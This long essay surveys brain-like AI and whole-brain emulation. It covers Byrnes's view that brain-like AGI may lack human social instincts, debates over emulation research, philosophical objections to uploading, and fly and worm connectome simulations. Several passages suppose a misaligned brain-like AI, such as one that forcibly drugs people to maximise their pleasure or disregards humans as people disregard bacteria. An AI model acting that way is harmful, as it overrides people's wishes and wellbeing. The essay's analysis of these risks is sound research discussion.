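Byrnes does think upbringing matters. He cites feral children and the neglected children of Romanian orphanages as evidence of how badly things can go without it. His rough formula is that suitable social instincts plus suitable experience would produce an AGI with prosocial values. He guesses that growing up in a human family would probably provide the right experience if the instincts were in place, though he doubts that raising an AGI this way would be necessary or practical.

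The 2026 revision gives childhood a smaller role. A brain-like AI would keep learning after it left its makers' care, much as children do when they grow up and move to a distant city, where they often find that other habits and beliefs suit them better, whether their parents like it or not. Byrnes therefore suggests that designers who want an AI to stay aligned for a long time should mostly ignore its childhood environment. The AI's eventual character would depend on its reward function and the real world, and designers can choose only the first of these. This is probably too strong as a general rule. Many people keep their first language and their parents' religion for life, and the claim is somewhat hard to reconcile with the evidence from orphanages.

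Installing human social instincts might not be enough either. In more recent work, Byrnes distinguishes a drive that makes other people's pleasure rewarding from one that makes their approval rewarding. A powerful AI with only the first drive might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He thinks the wish for approval restrains this tendency in humans by making them proud to follow norms and respect what others want, but he finds it hard to predict what the two drives would do together in a machine. The AI might also misjudge who deserves its sympathy, and treat people as people treat bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

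### How contested the account is

Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about learning from scratch, and Byrnes says he isn't really sure whether his version is mainstream. His 2026 round-up lists Hawkins and many researchers who build computer models of the brain as likely supporters. It also includes Randall O'Reilly, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on social drives and has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Asterisk magazine's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account "a remarkable synthesis". The article's author is not a neutral judge, because he
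 or she proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals.

Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, disagree with Byrnes. They think that evolution built specialized modules into the mind. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program would probably disagree with him too. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts life with useful abilities. If any of these critics is right, engineers who closely copied the cortex might also copy some human motives.

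The theory allows for more innate structure than its name suggests, including learning rules, large-scale wiring and the speed of learning in each area. The cortex could even run 50,000 different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition. He also imagines a bird that hatches able to recognize a good song but must learn to sing one by trial and error. Most people would call its song instinctive, even though the bird learned it from scratch.

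The evidence from newborns is suggestive but hard to interpret. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually gains control over the first year and beyond. But researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and bursts of music can also make newborns stick out theirs. Even when a young baby clearly does something useful, it may have learned to do it. By three months it has been awake for about four million seconds, and it may have begun learning in the womb.

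Byrnes's two subsystems may remind some critics of the "lizard brain", an idea from a discredited theory that evolution added the emotional and rational parts of the brain in layers on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes admits the resemblance but rejects the evolutionary story. He says that the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of the cortex, and that both subsystems have grown more elaborate since.

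Much of his warning would still hold if the 90% figure were wrong. It requires only that engineers could copy enough of the brain's learning to get intelligence without also getting concern for people.

The 2017 paper by O'Reilly, Herd and their colleagues challenges this by proposing that human-like thought may need social drives to develop. Byrnes finds the paper generally reasonable, and his own list of necessary drives includes one that might direct attention to people. The remaining dispute is whether intelligence also requires anything like goodwill.

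The sociopaths are good evidence that it doesn't, which is troubling enough for safety. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's broader view that no social instinct is essential. He notes that they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys, and presumably they all grew up among other people. So they don't show whether a mind with no social drives could become intelligent.

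### Herd's change of mind

Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2017 paper, wrote in 2025 that he no longer thought its framing adequate for aligning AGI, even if the AGI were fairly human-like. He argued that a brain-like AGI probably wouldn't have human prosocial instincts, because they are tricky to reverse-engineer, as Byrnes's long and rather solitary attempt has shown. He added that even with these instincts, humans are not well aligned outside their particular society, and an AGI would not live under the same social conditions.

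Herd supports the second reason with the history of genocide and slavery, which he doesn't think psychopathy or false beliefs can explain on their own. Psychopaths may help start such movements. Many ordinary people then persuade themselves that the victims deserve their treatment or are not really human, and others know better but go along because they fear for their families.

One reply is that these people do wrong partly because of peer pressure, and an AI might have no peers. But the opinion of others also keeps many people honest, and an AI without peers would lack that restraint too. Herd's reversal deserves some weight because he was rejecting his own published argument, but it is a change of judgement, and he reports no new experiment.

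### Whether brain-like AI would come before emulation

These objections don't apply to a faithful emulation. A copy of a whole brain would include the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it would start with the original person's drives, though they might change once it was running. But researchers working toward emulation may learn how to build brain-like AI first.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, gwern (2013) reported that emulations are "frequently regarded as being potentially highly untrustworthy and dangerous". An archived comment addressed to gwern, usually attributed to Yudkowsky though this is unconfirmed, attributes the danger to brain-inspired AI rather than to faithful uploads. The commenter had been surprised to find that everyone at a series of AI workshops wished uploads could come before AGI. But the neuroscience needed to make uploads seemed very likely to produce brain-inspired AI first,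 and this AI would have neither a human upbringing nor faithful human emotions.

Critics of emulation research have since developed this argument further on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that some parts of an emulation are much easier to get than others, so researchers will have partial emulations well before they have a whole one. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which couldn't talk or think, could count as a partial emulation if it captured something that makes brains powerful. AI companies could then use it in their own systems. In the critics' view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and most projects would stop in that range.

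Machine learning could make a brain-like machine less human-like. If researchers don't know how some part of the brain works, they can train a substitute until the whole model performs well. But it's easier to measure whether a model is useful than whether it is human-like. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually stop doing so, because it learns in a way that came from its training and not from the brain.

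Developers might not even need to understand the brain. They could train neural networks to imitate recordings of brain activity, much as they now train them to imitate text. A project that spent decades scanning ever larger pieces of brain would produce such data throughout, and someone would very likely use it before the first emulation of a complete person was ready to run.

Emulation projects could try to avoid this by copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and leaving out the rules of learning. The critics reply that such a model might be accurate for a minute or so but couldn't form lasting memories or new ideas, so it would be about as useful as a language model. A single secret project could in principle complete a full emulation without sharing its partial results, but the critics doubt it could stay secret long enough.

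Supporters of emulation can answer that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, as one of the critics grants. He explains that neuroscience has not yet got very far, which may be true, but it leaves the prediction with little precedent. Supporters can also answer that others may find the brain's learning algorithms first. According to the critics, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If such a company succeeded, an emulation project would add little dangerous knowledge.

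Another answer is that emulation could arrive quickly. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal that its originator, davidad, considers the first concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The proposal is attractive because people could run safety researchers at higher speed. But in January 2026 Byrnes guessed, with little confidence, that superintelligent brain-like AI was 5 to 25 years away, or between 2031 and 2051. It might therefore arrive before uploads, even if they had unlimited funding.

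The critics accept that a true human emulation would be well worth its own risks, and their case against research is weakest for connectomics. A wiring map does not by itself show how neurons learn, and Byrnes has argued that this mapping is good for AI safety. A map of the hypothalamus might help researchers find the circuits behind social instincts. Someone who accepted the argument about order could therefore fund the maps but not models of plasticity.

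## The case that copying brain structure would not yield a human mind

Advocates of emulation and people who worry about brain-like AI mostly agree that a faithful copy of a whole brain would have a mind close to the original's. Other critics doubt this. Some think a simulated brain would understand and feel nothing, even if it behaved like a person. Others think that a map of the wiring misses much of what makes a person who they are, or that a brain without a body and a world would not think as people do. These objections often appear together, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the others.

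### A simulated storm wets nothing

John Searle's best-known argument that an emulation might work and still lack a mind is the Chinese room thought experiment (*Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle, 1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes back the characters it prescribes, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property thoughts and wishes have of being about something.

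One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that a program copied from a real brain would understand Chinese. Searle answered by changing the story so that the man operates a huge set of water pipes and valves, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows rules for which valves to open, and the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's firing but lack the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

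Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine, and he allowed that another machine could think if it had equivalent causal powers. But he denied that a program could supply those powers. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of a mind to think.

Many critics answer that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. This reply relies on our intuitions about a feat nobody could perform. According to SIUE's *Searle*, a university outline of one of his later articles, Searle himself held that no single neuron has a mind, although neurons together cause one. So one component's failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence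 that the whole system doesn't understand it.

Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation, lists variants of the storm comparison that use digestion, tornadoes, fire and photosynthesis. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci favours the photosynthesis version. Disagreeable Me's *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes him telling Eliezer Yudkowsky that a computer can simulate all the chemical reactions, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar".

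*Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014) uses this argument against Chalmers, whose essay it directly follows in *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014). Chalmers had asked whether a functional isomorph of a brain, a copy whose parts affect one another exactly as the original's do, would be conscious. Pigliucci replies that such a copy may be only a simulation, which could not take the place of the real thing.

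Pigliucci's essay contains a second argument, according to an analysis published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The argument is that engineers would have to know how to build a functional isomorph to make a conscious upload, and nobody knows what that would take, so conscious uploading is impossible. At most, this shows that nobody could do it now.

Conscious Entities (2014), a philosophy blog, gives a more careful version of the point about storms. A simulation reproduces only the features of a thing that are relevant to some purpose. Someone can simulate a trip to Paris from home because their location is irrelevant to describing the route, though it is essential to visiting the city. Nobody knows which features of a brain are relevant to consciousness, so it begs the question to assume either that a computer program would capture them or that it would miss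 them, and the storm example therefore illustrates Searle's view without proving it.

Searle and Pigliucci are both concerned with understanding and consciousness. The Chinese room gives perfect answers by hypothesis, so someone who agrees with Searle can still grant that an emulation would behave just as the original did. The emulation of a jealous man would read his wife's letters. Searle could deny that it felt jealous, and even that it really wanted to know what the letters said, since wanting something requires intentionality, but the effect on the wife would be the same. The objection matters more to people who hope to survive as uploads, or who wonder whether switching one off would be wrong.

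### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but adds that we have no idea how a system of neurons could be either. To show that the material makes no difference, he imagines changing it gradually. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a similar procedure in 1988. According to The New Atlantis, Moravec's robot surgeon models a few neurons at a time until it can predict their firing exactly, then overrides their output with the model's.

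Chalmers's argument runs as follows:

1. A device takes the place of one neuron and responds to every input exactly as that neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before.
2. The surgeons repeat this until no neurons remain. At every stage the person behaves normally and, if asked, says that he is conscious.
3. Along the way his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
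4. If it vanished suddenly, one replacement would separate a full conscious life from none at all. The surgeons could then divide that component into ten smaller parts and replace them in turn. Either consciousness would fade across the ten, or it would vanish at one of them, and the surgeons could divide that part too. In the end a single tiny part would switch off a whole mind, which seems extremely unlikely.
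5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw only in black and white, say, while he went on describing colours and believed that nothing had changed. He would be conscious but badly out of touch with his own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible as well.
6. So consciousness most probably stays, and the fully replaced brain is conscious.

Chalmers infers that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", a property that any two systems share if they have the same pattern of causal organisation. He replies to Searle that a simulated storm is dry because wetness is not an organizational invariant, but a simulated computer really is a computer because being a computer is one. Searle's examples all involve properties that simulation fails to reproduce, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is one of them.

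Probably the best answer to Chalmers is that the person's testimony is no evidence either way, because the set-up guarantees it. Each device sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so the person would go on saying that all was well whether or not his experience was fading. The argument then rests on step 5, the claim that a conscious being could not be so wrong about his own experience. That may be true of everyone we know, but none of them has had neurons replaced by devices. If experience depends on living tissue and speech depends only on signals, gradual replacement would make the person's experience fade while leaving his speech unchanged.

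Chalmers grants that this is logically possible, but predicts that few people will take it seriously once they have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains. He may be right about what people would believe, but that would not settle whether they were correct. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* offers a different test in reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who had imagined an upload that was a zombie, behaving like a person but experiencing nothing. It argues that someone who was conscious while uploaded would know it. It also concedes that a zombie would make the same claim, so the test could satisfy only the uploaded person.

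The argument also assumes that exact replacement devices are possible. Chalmers acknowledges that if a neuron did something no computation could reproduce, no computer could be a functional isomorph of the brain. Even if his reasoning is sound, it applies only to copies that include everything relevant.

### Mandelbaum on the missing chemistry

In *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether running a connectome on new hardware would reproduce someone's personality, intelligence and experience. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that every mental event is a physical event. He also sees the appeal of emulation, which would let engineers copy a mind without first understanding it. Sandberg once estimated a 50% chance of success by 2064, but that timetable depends on copying the brain at a convenient level of detail.

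Mandelbaum argues that copying the connectome is not enough to copy the mind, because a wiring diagram leaves out the hormones and neuromodulators that affect people's psychology. These are why a drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy, probably without altering any connections. Two brains with the same connectome could therefore differ in mood, energy and temperament. In his example, your connectome might end up as "a sickly sloth" when you are a dynamo.

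People who still want to emulate minds then have two options, according to Mandelbaum. They can become "subneural functionalists", who hold that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it, which keeps functionalism but requires far more data. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain's own machinery is essential to experience, so no ordinary computer could be conscious.

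The two main rivals to the biological theory are more favorable to emulation. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. A silicon system could presumably meet either condition.

The philosopher Ned Block uses an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960 to argue against both theories. People glimpsed three rows of four letters, which then disappeared. If a cue told them which row to report, they could name three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve letters. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can use only a few. If he is right, people are conscious of more than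 is available to thought and speech, and neither theory can be correct.

Other philosophers dispute the inference. Perhaps people have only a vague impression of most of the letters until the cue draws their attention to one row. Even if Block is right that consciousness is not the same as availability, that does not show that consciousness requires neurons, since some other function might produce it. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few still in contention.

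He then tries to connect consciousness to motives. Desiring something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and therefore might do nothing. It might also lack beliefs, if part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. A billion such uploads would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to control.

The claim that a model without feelings would be idle is weaker than the argument from chemistry. If a model reproduced all the brain's causal dynamics, it would send the signals that raise an arm or start a sentence, whether or not it felt anything. A lack of feeling could not make it idle unless the model also left out part of those dynamics. Leaving out dopamine could make it idle, because dopamine changes what neurons do.

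Mandelbaum therefore mainly attacks the second premise of the argument that a copied brain keeps human dispositions, namely that an emulation reproduces the brain's causal organisation finely enough. If both the biological theory and his claim about desire were true, he would also reject the first premise, that dispositions depend on causal organisation. The same organisation in silicon would then not have the same desires, although it might still behave as if it did.

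Supporters of emulation can accept much of this. Schons says that any viable emulation must include neuromodulators, and level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder includes neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum is right that every extra level of detail postpones the result. But he moves rather quickly from the fact that some chemistry matters to the possibility that engineers would have to copy a brain molecule by molecule. Drug effects are evidence only that some chemistry matters. Many drugs work by changing how much of a chemical is available across large parts of the brain, and a model might represent that fairly coarsely.

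### Piccinini on exact copies

In "The Myth of Mind Uploading," a chapter in *The Mind-Technology Problem* (Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito, 2021), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that copying more than the brain's wiring would still not be enough. He sets a demanding standard, which he calls precise functional equivalence. The copy must think and feel as one particular person does, with the same quirks of character, and keep developing as that person would.

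One digital computer can simulate another exactly, because both work in discrete steps on strings of digits. Piccinini holds that brains are not digital in this sense, so a computer can only approximate them with equations. He lists eight obstacles to a good enough approximation.

Several objections concern the data needed to copy a brain. Freezing a brain to slice it destroys its activity, and the same wiring can support different activity in different individuals. Finer measurements of a living brain tend to do more damage to it. Even if a scan were 99.99% accurate, which Piccinini considers unrealistic, it would get ten million neurons and tens of billions of connections wrong.

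Limited knowledge of the brain is another obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could emulate a brain without understanding all of it, but Piccinini replies that modellers must know which details produce an effect to be sure of including them. Researchers know least about abilities that other animals lack, such as language, because they cannot ethically experiment on people as they do on rats and monkeys.

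The remaining obstacles concern computation. Modellers simplify their equations to make them solvable, and solve them only approximately. Brains are so sensitive to small differences that any model would soon diverge from the brain it copies. Finally, computing power will not grow forever.

He considers gradual replacement no more practical. Replacing one neuron every second, together with its thousands of connections, would take surgeons more than 3,000 years. Operating on larger pieces would mean fewer but longer operations, and damage to the surrounding tissue would accumulate.

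Piccinini thus rejects the second premise about dispositions, as Mandelbaum does. Mandelbaum thinks that the usual plan leaves out relevant parts of the brain, whereas Piccinini thinks that no plan could measure and model one person's brain closely enough. Piccinini grants the first premise, at least provisionally, by assuming for most of the chapter that thinking is a kind of computation. The obstacles he describes also count against the second premise of Chalmers's own emulation argument, that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain, though less directly, because Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

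Questions about character probably don't require precise functional equivalence. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard tolerates errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so rounding errors and chaotic divergence need not matter much under it. A more serious problem is that modellers might unknowingly leave something out. If the missing part affected shyness, for example, the errors would not average out, and the emulation would be a consistently different person.

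Piccinini then asks whether the copy would be conscious if someone overcame every obstacle. His answer depends on whether consciousness is "medium independent". Sending a message is medium independent because sound waves, radio or ink can all carry it, but blending food is not, because a blender has to act on something soft enough to blend. Computation is medium independent, so if consciousness is only computation, an exact set of replacement parts would be conscious. If consciousness requires particular physical effects or qualities, digital parts would not be enough, and nobody knows what would be.

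He is more sceptical of simulation than of replacement. A program running on an ordinary computer, he says, only produces a series of descriptions of the brain's computations, without performing them. So even if consciousness is computation, a simulation would probably need hardware causally structured like neural circuits to be conscious. This would limit what Chalmers could conclude from replacing neurons one by one.

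Chalmers has a possible answer, because in one version of his procedure the devices that replace neurons send their processing by radio to a computer. By the end, the computer does everything the missing neurons did and still moves the person's limbs. It is hard to see why such a system would count as only a description of a brain. Piccinini could reply that the radio links preserve some causal structure that an ordinary program lacks, but he would then have to say at what point consciousness would end as the links were moved inside the computer.

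Finally, Piccinini argues that a person could not survive by being simulated. If engineers can make one simulation they can make many, and none has a better claim than the others to be the original, just as no photocopy is the original sheet. This is an argument only against the copies being the same person, since they could all still have that person's temper.

### Minds, bodies and surroundings

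Even a perfect copy of a brain would be a copy of only one organ. Researchers in embodied cognition hold that the rest of the body does more than deliver signals to the brain and carry out its orders. Lorrimar (2019), in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, describes three versions of the idea, which she takes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro:

- **Conceptualization:** the concepts a creature can form depend on its senses and movements.
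- **Replacement:** direct interaction between the body and its surroundings does much of the work that other theories assign to representations inside the head.
- **Constitution:** things outside the brain are literally parts of the mind, as a notebook might be part of someone's memory.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson cite metaphors as evidence that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience. We call a welcome warm because affection often comes with the warmth of another body, and we say that prices rise because the level in a glass rises as we fill it. If so, a mind that had never had a body would probably lack many ordinary human concepts.

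An emulation, by contrast, would start with the memories of someone who had lived in a body. Lorrimar suggests that its metaphors would still make sense, much as people who go deaf late in life tend to keep the speech they learned earlier. So the evidence from metaphor counts more strongly against a new brain-like AI with no body than against the copy of an adult.

Chalmers reports that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who had raised embodiment as an objection to him, also argued that values require a rich environment. Without values, Heylighen argued, a machine would improve itself ever more slowly instead of exploding in intelligence. If he is right, copying a brain into an empty computer would not preserve what its owner cared about, because caring depends partly on having things to care for and a body that can come to harm.

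The usual reply is to give the emulation either a robot body or a simulated body and world. Chalmers points out that Heylighen's worry about values does not apply to a machine that lives in a rich environment. Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploading to happen, also thinks a new body would be necessary, because so much human thought concerns physical needs and desires. Bostrom has proposed simulated bodies that would give uploads the same sensations as ordinary bodies do.

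Mandelbaum, a critic of uploading, agrees that embodiment is only a small obstacle. Requiring embodiment restricts an emulation's surroundings, not the material it can run on, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely add inputs, outputs and objects to handle.

That seems right about whether a body is possible, but it may understate how much the choice of body matters. A simulated body need not get tired, fall ill or age, so its makers would have to decide which of these to include. They might well leave out pain, for seemingly kind reasons. A brain copied from a cautious woman would then receive none of the signals that had kept her cautious, and over time she might become reckless even though her neurons were faithful copies. The argument from embodiment therefore shows that part of what sustains human motives lies outside the brain, where a brain scan would not find it, but it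 does not show that an emulation must lack those motives.

| Objection | Sense of resemblance it denies | Senses it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation is not duplication (Searle, Pigliucci) | Consciousness and, for Searle, real understanding | Outward behaviour, similar steps in thinking, and motives in the sense of tendencies to act |
| The connectome is too little (Mandelbaum) | The same motives and temperament, and with them the same person | Similar ways of thinking, if belief and reasoning do not depend on feeling |
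| No copy of one person can be exact enough (Piccinini) | Being the same person, with exactly that person's character | Outward behaviour typical of people in general |
| Minds depend on bodies and surroundings (Heylighen) | Human ways of thinking and human motives, in a brain copied alone | All five, if the emulation has a suitable body and world |

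## Does wiring determine behaviour? Evidence from worm and fly models

Experiments can partly test Mandelbaum's objection that a wiring diagram leaves out too much. Several teams have built running models from the complete connectomes of the roundworm and the fruit fly. A worm is a poor proxy for a person, but if wiring alone determines behaviour in any animal, it should do so in a worm.

### A worm with 302 neurons

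The usual laboratory form of *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986 and have since mapped nine more individuals. Forty years after the first map, nobody has built a faithful emulation of the animal.

Researchers have built partial models of the worm. OpenWorm, an open-science project, has built a simulated body that crawls and swims when programmers send its muscles a rhythmic signal. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, joins a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, so that each affects the others. The simulated worm zigzags towards a target, much as real worms do. But its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

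Progress has been slow partly because neurons are hard to record in living worms. As a worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that no current software can track. According to Schons, even the best recordings capture fewer than a third of the neurons when the worm can move freely. Modellers therefore have to guess much of what each neuron does with its input.

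Another reason is that wiring may not be enough. When researchers measured how activity spreads through a worm's nervous system, the anatomical connections alone predicted it poorly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), take this as evidence that chemical signals travelling outside the synapses matter. They also cite work on the worm and on a small group of neurons that controls the crustacean stomach, which suggests that wiring limits the ways a circuit might work but does not determine which one it uses.

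### Running the fly's connectome

Shiu, Sterne and their colleagues had more success with the fruit fly, although it has several hundred times as many neurons. They modelled all 127,400 neurons in a connectome of the adult brain, using one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that is still biologically plausible. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ and an input $g_i$, which change as follows:

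$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Without input, the voltage returns to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −52 millivolts, at a rate set by $T$, which is about 20 milliseconds. When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$. The jump is positive if $j$ releases a chemical that excites other neurons and negative if it releases one that inhibits them. The input then fades at a rate set by $\tau$, which is 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

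The team took almost every number from earlier experiments and models. They adjusted only one, the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. Without training the model, they switched on some of its sensory neurons and watched where the activity went.

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and MN9 fired. When they activated those on only one side, the MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, which fits how real flies bend the proboscis towards food.

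To check that this depended on the fly's actual wiring, they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 robustly in every run with the true connectome, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths.

The team also tested the model's predictions in living flies. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, in flies bred for the purpose, and switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%, because most types had no effect on the proboscis. The 10 correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

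In another test, the model's prediction conflicted with earlier work, which had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e helps attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel the effect of very strong sugar. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

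The model did well on grooming too. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there detect something. When the team activated 147 of these neurons in the model, activity spread to members of every group of cells that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. Two kinds of touch neuron connect directly to one of those cells, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first kind would strongly excite the cell, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Counting synapses alone would probably have led to the wrong prediction, that both kinds would excite it. The model suggested that three inhibitory neurons were cancelling the effect of the second kind, which the team had not yet tested.

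Of 164 predictions, 91% matched the experiments. Without the 106 proboscis tests, where guessing "no" would usually have been right, 84% matched. This is strong evidence that the fly's wiring determines much of how it responds to particular tastes and touches.

The model missed the roles of two types of neuron. One, called Phantom, is inhibitory. The model may have missed it because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, which leaves an inhibitory neuron no background activity to suppress. The other, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding in real flies. The team suspected that it works through neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model leaves out. In Usnea neurons alone, they suppressed a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides. This affected feeding in the same way as silencing the neurons entirely. Usnea is an experimentally supported example of Mandelbaum's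 objection about missing chemistry.

The model has no hunger either. A real fly's response to sugar depends on how recently it has eaten, and the team's earlier experiments suggested that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. In the model, the experimenter sets the firing rate of those neurons, and this stands in for appetite. So the model reproduces the path from taste to movement, but the part that most resembles a motive comes from outside it. Modellers could presumably add hunger, but they would need to know how it works, and they can't learn that from the wiring diagram alone.

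### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu, that paper's first author, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. In March 2026 Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video. In the video, a virtual fly follows a trail of taste towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

The company's technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the announcement. It describes the fly as an integration of existing brain and body models:

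| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Central brain | The 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, based on the connectome |
| Vision | A separate model of 64 types of visual neuron, based on the connectome and on training for a visual task |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
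| Strength of the links between brain and body | Numbers that the team chose by hand |
| Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger | Largely missing |

The simulation runs in a loop. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the connectome, and the program reads the firing of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, MN9 controls feeding, another type controls forward speed, and another triggers grooming. The controllers turn these signals into joint movements, which change what the fly senses. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which the company admits may be too slow for some behaviours.

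Eon Systems compares this arrangement to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. Earlier experiments had linked each of the chosen neurons to the behaviour in question. But a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals down from the brain, and they work in groups. The post calls the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. The neurons that trigger escape from an approaching object respond in the brain model, but the team had not yet connected them to the body.

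The company says its results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce the full range of a fly's behaviour, which it expects would require additional learning, more detailed connections between brain and body, and more recordings of neural activity. On this account, "uploaded" was the wrong word, since the brain model contributes decisions about when to walk, turn, groom and eat, while the trained controllers produce the walking gait.

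### A worm brain that walks like a fly

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted a deliberately absurd counterexample. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) joined a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk.

They built it in four stages:

1. They made a simple running model of the worm's 302 neurons. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and whether it excited or inhibited by the chemical the neuron releases.
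2. They took a simulated fly body with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors that report the angles of its legs and body and how fast these change. They sent the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so that a signal about a knee might arrive at a neuron that detects smells.
3. They added an artificial neural network that read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to the fly's legs.
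4. They trained this added network by deep reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real walking flies. They left the worm's own connections unchanged.

The creature walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination, even though its connectome came from a worm, which has no legs. The fly's brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Brunton and her colleagues concluded that the exercise taught them nothing about either animal. In their view, the worm connectome only supplied varied activity, which the added network learned to convert into steps.

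The sphinx makes walking weak evidence of faithful copying, for a reason that a ratio makes clear. Someone who sees a model walk should become more confident that it is a faithful copy only to the extent that faithful models walk more often than unfaithful ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{it walks}\mid\text{it is faithful})}{P(\text{it walks}\mid\text{it is not faithful})}$$

If a model has had no training, the chance that it would walk with the wrong wiring is probably tiny, because most networks attached to a set of legs would make them twitch or collapse. Training that rewards walking raises that chance. If training can make even a worm's brain walk like a fly, then walking is about as likely with the wrong wiring as with the right wiring, and seeing a model walk should hardly change anyone's mind.

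The sphinx is an inexact parody of Eon's fly, because its trained network had to build each step from the activity of the worm's neurons, while Eon's brain model sends only simple commands to controllers that can already produce walking. The fly's gait is therefore even weaker evidence about Eon's brain model. But the choice of what to do, such as stopping to groom when dust lands, may still depend on the fly's real wiring. The 2024 experiments with shuffled connections give some reason to think that feeding does.

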